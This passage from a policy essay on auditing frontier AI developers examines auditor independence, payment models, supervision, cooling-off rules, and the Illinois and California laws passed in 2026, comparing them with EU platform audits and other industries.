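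Kalkar and colleagues worry that this will make it normal to evaluate companies on the companies' own terms. The pilot shows that an evaluator inside the company can find things that outsiders would miss. But Anthropic made its promise unilaterally, so it could presumably withdraw it unilaterally too. Better access doesn't make an evaluator independent if the company can revoke that access.

### Who hires, and who pays?

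Other industries have tried many arrangements. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and found large differences in who selects and pays the auditor. In the United States, for example, public agencies inspect nursing homes, while private firms test children's toys. The main options for AI each solve a different problem:

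| Arrangement | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays, under conflict-of-interest rules | Fees that depend on the result, and auditors who own shares in the client | The auditor's hope of getting hired again |
| All developers pay a levy, and an independent body assigns the auditors | The developer's power to pick a lenient auditor | Whether the auditor does the work properly |
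| A regulator pays | The auditor's financial dependence on the developer | Budget cuts and political pressure |
| An insurer pays | The auditor's reason to flatter the developer | Harm that never leads to an insurance claim |
| Government inspectors do the audit | Dependence on fees and, if the law gives them powers, on invitations | Staff shortages, missing expertise and pressure from managers |
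| An internal team audits and reports to the board | Slow or limited access to information | The auditors' dependence on their employer |
| A public body inspects the auditors | Careless or dishonest audits that nobody would otherwise notice | Who chooses and pays for the original audit |

Conflict-of-interest rules are the easiest to introduce. They usually ban fees that depend on the audit's result, but Brundage and colleagues point out that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still believe that a harsh report will lose it the next contract. Another common rule limits how much of an auditing firm's income may come from one client, often to 10% or 15%, but this is hard to meet in such a small industry. A firm that worked only for frontier developers and charged them equal fees would need ten clients to stay within 10%, and ten is most of the market.

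Funding audits through a levy removes the developer's choice of auditor. If ten developers with a combined revenue of $100 billion each paid 0.02% of their revenue into a fund, it would raise $20 million a year, enough for ten audits at $2 million each. A company with $600 million in revenue would pay $120,000, much less than the $2 million its own audit would cost. The independent body could then draw each auditor by lot from the teams with the right expertise, since a random choice among all auditors might send cyber specialists to examine biological safeguards.

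This is the best-supported option, because the experiment in Gujarat combined a central fund with random assignment and greatly reduced false reporting. But the experiment also included repeat measurements, so it doesn't show that a levy would work without them.

Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate information about risk, and Brundage and colleagues consider it particularly promising to have insurers or regulators pay auditors. But an insurer mainly cares about losses that lead to claims. A fraud victim who doesn't know which chatbot the fraudster used will probably never make a claim against its developer, so an insurer has little reason to pay an auditor to look for such fraud. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for ordinary business uses of AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI-related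 harm from their policies.

Government inspectors don't need to win the developer's next contract, but they can miss problems too. Raji and colleagues describe how the US government's standards institute regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring whether it made more errors for some ethnic groups. The institute examined this only after outside researchers had published such a comparison. A regulator's managers may also overrule their own specialists when a manufacturer asks, as happened with the 737 MAX.

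Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one payment model, because there is little evidence on the alternatives. They ask for progress towards better models by the end of 2026, before the industry grows much further around the current one. The laws passed since their paper was published let the audited company pay.

### Auditors on the payroll

An internal audit team works for the company but reports to its board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Such teams are standard in banks and listed companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI developers could use one to examine their models, the systems around them (such as monitoring and incident response) and the way they make safety decisions. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for companies to make someone responsible for telling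 the board whether their risk management is adequate, but companies can decide who does the work.

An internal audit team has some advantages in checking misuse prevention. It could plant test cases in the reviewers' queue every day, and few outsiders would need to see users' private conversations. Major models appear roughly every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues, so an annual outside audit can miss several releases.

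But the team's members still depend on the company for their careers. Raji and colleagues cite Google researchers who lost their jobs in a dispute over a paper critical of large language models, and reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Neither group was a formal audit team that could report directly to the board. That status might have protected them, but it would offer less protection in a company whose founder dominates the board.

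Companies can also hire outside specialists to work under an internal head of audit, which adds missing skills but leaves the company in control. An internal team is most useful if outside auditors repeat a random sample of its tests. Those auditors could then rely on the team's daily records where the results agree and investigate where they differ.

### Who checks the auditors?

The PCAOB supervises the auditors of US listed companies but doesn't choose or pay them. It sets standards for their work, inspects it and can punish firms that do it badly. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI. Government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

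A separate auditor could repeat some audits with the same access as the first. An inspector who reads only the first auditor's files will find missing paperwork but may not notice an invented result. Gujarat's statewide reform had this weakness because it left out repeat audits.

How strict supervision must be depends on who hires the auditor. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $1 million in profit from a developer over the next five years, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. Issuing the report would cost the auditor $300,000 on average. If the supervisor repeats one audit in five and always notices suppressed findings in those it repeats, the penalty for suppression must exceed $1.5 million ($300,000 ÷ 0.2) to make honesty more profitable. If the supervisor notices only half of them, the penalty must exceed $3 million.

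A small evaluation organisation may not be able to pay a penalty that large, so the supervisor would need to threaten its licence. But if the developer can't influence who gets the next contract, an auditor no longer loses $300,000 by being honest, and a much smaller penalty will be enough. Supervision and independent selection therefore work better together than either does alone.

The industry could also come to influence the supervisor. Brundage and colleagues want many of the supervisor's board members to come from outside both AI and auditing, and want it to have several sources of funding. They also suggest letting more than one government appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controls it. Governments might take a long time to negotiate that, but a national body could start with the first two protections.

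### Changing sides

Someone who audits a former employer may be judging decisions they helped make, and an auditor who hopes to join the company has a reason to please it. Many professions therefore require a cooling-off period between working for a company and auditing it. Brundage and colleagues want one for moves in both directions. Charnock and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods to protect trade secrets, since an evaluator who has seen one developer's plans might otherwise take them to a competitor.

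Making former employees wait a long time before they can audit the company would exclude many of the few people who understand its systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could still advise on narrow technical questions as subcontractors, but not lead the audit. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and anyone else on the team should disclose theirs. Using recent employees as subcontractors is a reasonable compromise only if the lead auditor can understand and challenge their work. Otherwise, they will in effect be leading the audit.

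Consulting creates a similar conflict. A ban on judging one's own work would stop a firm from auditing a safeguard it designed, but the firm might still be lenient with the developer to protect a large contract for unrelated work. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend strict boundaries between auditing and other services. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation business. It would be hard to call that business independent if it ever audited Anthropic.

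### Illinois requires an audit but lets the developer choose

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to have an outside audit every year. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate passed it 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to companies with models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and annual revenue above $500 million, the same thresholds as California's SB 53.

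The developer selects and pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. Neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the Act doesn't define that term, so it's unclear whether a consulting contract would count. The Act also sets no cooling-off period and no limit on how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

Auditors must show that they are competent, including through experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. No public body licenses them. A large accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in a few specialists.

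The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can require auditors to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits make leaks less likely but also make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work later.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both can ask to see the report, but that copy is redacted too. The report must describe the auditor's methods, list the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and include the lead auditor's signature. Brundage and colleagues cite research showing that requiring a signature improved results in financial auditing.

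The law firm Cooley is partly right to describe the Act as a shift towards making companies show that their processes operate as intended. A developer must follow its own safety framework, so an auditor who finds that staff ignored it has found a violation. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which could include checking whether those controls work in practice.

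But the developer writes the framework. If the developer promises that staff will review dangerous accounts within 30 days, an auditor can confirm that they do, even if most attackers need only a week. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test whether the promised safeguards are good enough. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the Act doesn't require the developer to adopt them. The Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and failing to follow the framework counts as a violation.

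The framework is also only required to cover catastrophic risks, so an auditor could find full compliance at a company that does almost nothing about romance scams. Kalkar and colleagues argue more broadly that current laws and bills concentrate on frontier developers and catastrophic risk, and neglect everyday harm and the companies that build AI into their own services.

Summaries give different start dates for the law because its duties begin at different times. Cooley gives 1 January 2028 as the effective date. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) give 1 January 2027, as does LegiScan's summary of the bill. Large developers must register with the state and pay fees from 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.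 Only the audit duty has a grace period, which gives a company 90 days after it qualifies as a large developer. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

Illinois could fix part of the selection problem with a small amendment that has the state collect audit fees from large developers and assign the auditors itself. The Act already makes these developers share the state's cost of administering it, so the state could collect the audit fees the same way.

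Developers may end up following a federal law instead of the Illinois rules, because the Illinois Act lets them comply through federal rules that the state has recognised as equivalent, if those rules include comparable outside audits. Kalkar and colleagues list one candidate, the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026. It would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department.

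### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026, as CIO Dive reported. Neither makes a developer hire an auditor.

AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law on AI. The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), doesn't stop the audited company from choosing and paying the auditor. But it forbids auditors to judge their own work or to have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

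Its cooling-off rule applies only to people moving from the client to the auditing firm. The firm can't assign anyone who had an important role at the client in the matter under audit during the previous 12 months. Auditors can't look for a job with the client during the audit, but they can start looking the day after it ends. Earlier drafts would have made them wait 12 months. Dropping the wait leaves auditors with a motive to please a client that might later hire them, though lawmakers may have had good reason to worry about the shortage of experts.

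SB 813 also creates the status of "independent verification organization" for auditors that demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and the application process. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), these organisations can accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

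| | Illinois Act | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year, if it is large enough | No | No |
| Who chooses and pays? | The developer | Normally the audited company | Normally the audited company |
| What does the audit test? | Compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, plus internal controls | Controls needed to comply with state law | The same, though the auditor must also show expertise in assessing risk |
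| Who must receive the findings? | The public and state officials, with redactions | The audited company | Nobody outside the company |
| When does the main duty start? | January 2028 | January 2029 | State criteria due by January 2028 |

According to an analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final definition of an audit covers only controls needed for compliance with state law. A verification organisation can still offer to test whether safeguards work, but the law doesn't require this.

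Lawmakers also improved the bill by reducing the protection a certificate gave developers against lawsuits over harm caused by their models. In early versions, the certificate was a defence. Later, it created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This makes a lenient certificate much less valuable, because a court can consider what the auditor examined and how well.

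### What Europe's platform audits can teach

Europe has longer experience with compulsory audits of technology companies. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines must assess the risks their services create. They must also pay for an independent audit every year, and they choose the auditor.

The Act's conflict rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. If the audit isn't fully positive, the platform must explain within a month how it will carry out the recommendations, or why it won't.

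Cooley cites these audits as part of an international trend towards outside checks on technology companies, but a trend in lawmaking isn't evidence that the checks work. The largest platforms all have to be audited, so researchers can't easily compare them with similar platforms that aren't. The Act also doesn't require anyone to repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests, so a good result may mean that the platform is safe or that the auditor was lenient. The European audits therefore can't show whether conflict-of-interest rules are enough when the company chooses its auditor.

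The clearest measurements still come from Gujarat, where audits under the old system were also compulsory and paid for by the audited companies. Auditors there could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, a far shorter limit than in Europe, but they still misreported on a large scale. AI auditors may behave better because they have more valuable reputations to lose than a firm that charged $200 for a pollution report, but it would be unwise to assume so without repeating some of the AI auditors' tests.

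### Liability and whistleblowers

An auditor who expects no consequences for a careless report has less reason to be careful. After the Rana Plaza collapse, Canadian courts ruled that any duty the auditor might have owed to workers covered only the tasks in its contract. The Illinois Act penalizes developers that break its rules but not an auditor who signs a misleading report, though other laws, such as those against fraud, might still apply. California, by contrast, can remove an auditor from its register and refer the case to the attorney general.

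Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors with unlimited liability might refuse to examine the riskiest systems, because they have far less money than developers and one mistake could bankrupt them. A developer might also sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for testers that could also limit auditors' liability, but they warn against leaving victims with nobody to hold responsible.

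A sensible rule would protect an auditor who used a suitable method, disclosed its limits and still missed something, but not one who hid a finding or never did the test. Courts could tell these cases apart only if auditors kept good records. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years, which should help.

Employees can reveal things that neither the auditing firm nor the developer wants to report. AB 1405 protects auditing firms' employees who report violations to the state, and lets anyone report misconduct by a registered auditor. Protections like these would have been useful to the auditor in Myanmar whose supervisor cut her findings from 20 to nine.

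Illinois focuses on the developer's staff. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who reports a problem monthly updates on the investigation. The Act's main protections apply to employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Another provision protects employees more generally when they report violations of the Act. A reviewer who complains that managers ignore ordinary fraud may not be protected by either provision, because ignoring ordinary fraud doesn't violate the Act.

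### Too few auditors?

Auditors are scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialist non-profits and government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, Apollo Research 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute more than 100 technical staff.

Whether there are enough specialists depends on the kind of audit. If an audit takes ten specialists six months, auditing 12 developers a year would occupy 60 people, which would be difficult but possible. If each developer needed two permanent teams of 15, the total would be 360, which might be everyone in the field. These figures are illustrative, but they are a reason to start with moderate audits of a few companies instead of continuous audits of all of them.

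Brundage and colleagues also want to train academic researchers, and to let large professional firms work with small specialist ones. Audits of misuse prevention should be easier to staff than audits of the models themselves, because fraud investigators, former content moderators and accountants can check whether a company acted on its flags, and few of them would need to understand how a model works internally.

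Shortages also make capture more likely. If only three teams can do the work, a regulator will hesitate to ban one of them, even if its reports are bad. So accreditation shouldn't be so expensive that only the largest firms can afford it.

### Cost, secrecy and rules that age badly

If the law makes every company buy the same audit, small developers can fairly complain about the cost. Illinois avoids most of this problem by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million, but that also exempts small companies with very capable models. If a levy based on revenue funded the audits, a regulator could audit those companies without charging them more than they can afford.

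Security is a stronger objection when the developer can't choose its auditor, because it would have to open its systems to people it may not trust, and the same team might audit several competitors. The developer should be able to object to an auditor for a stated reason, such as a link to a competitor, but an independent body should decide whether the reason is valid. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising their work and limiting what they can take off the premises. An audit of account reviews rarely needs access to the model's weights, which are usually the most valuable thing to steal.

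Lawmakers could also write the wrong standards into law. Brundage and colleagues note that there are no agreed, detailed criteria yet for auditing frontier AI, and that models can change within months while formal standards take years to develop. A law that specified today's jailbreak tests would soon reward companies for passing obsolete tests. Illinois and California avoid this by referring to accepted standards and best practice. But until the field agrees what those are, an auditor can choose an easy test and still claim to follow the law.

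This is a good reason to keep test methods out of legislation, but it doesn't justify delaying rules on who picks the auditor, who pays and who repeats a sample of the work. New models won't make those rules outdated, and the rules will be harder to introduce once auditing firms depend on contracts with the companies they audit.
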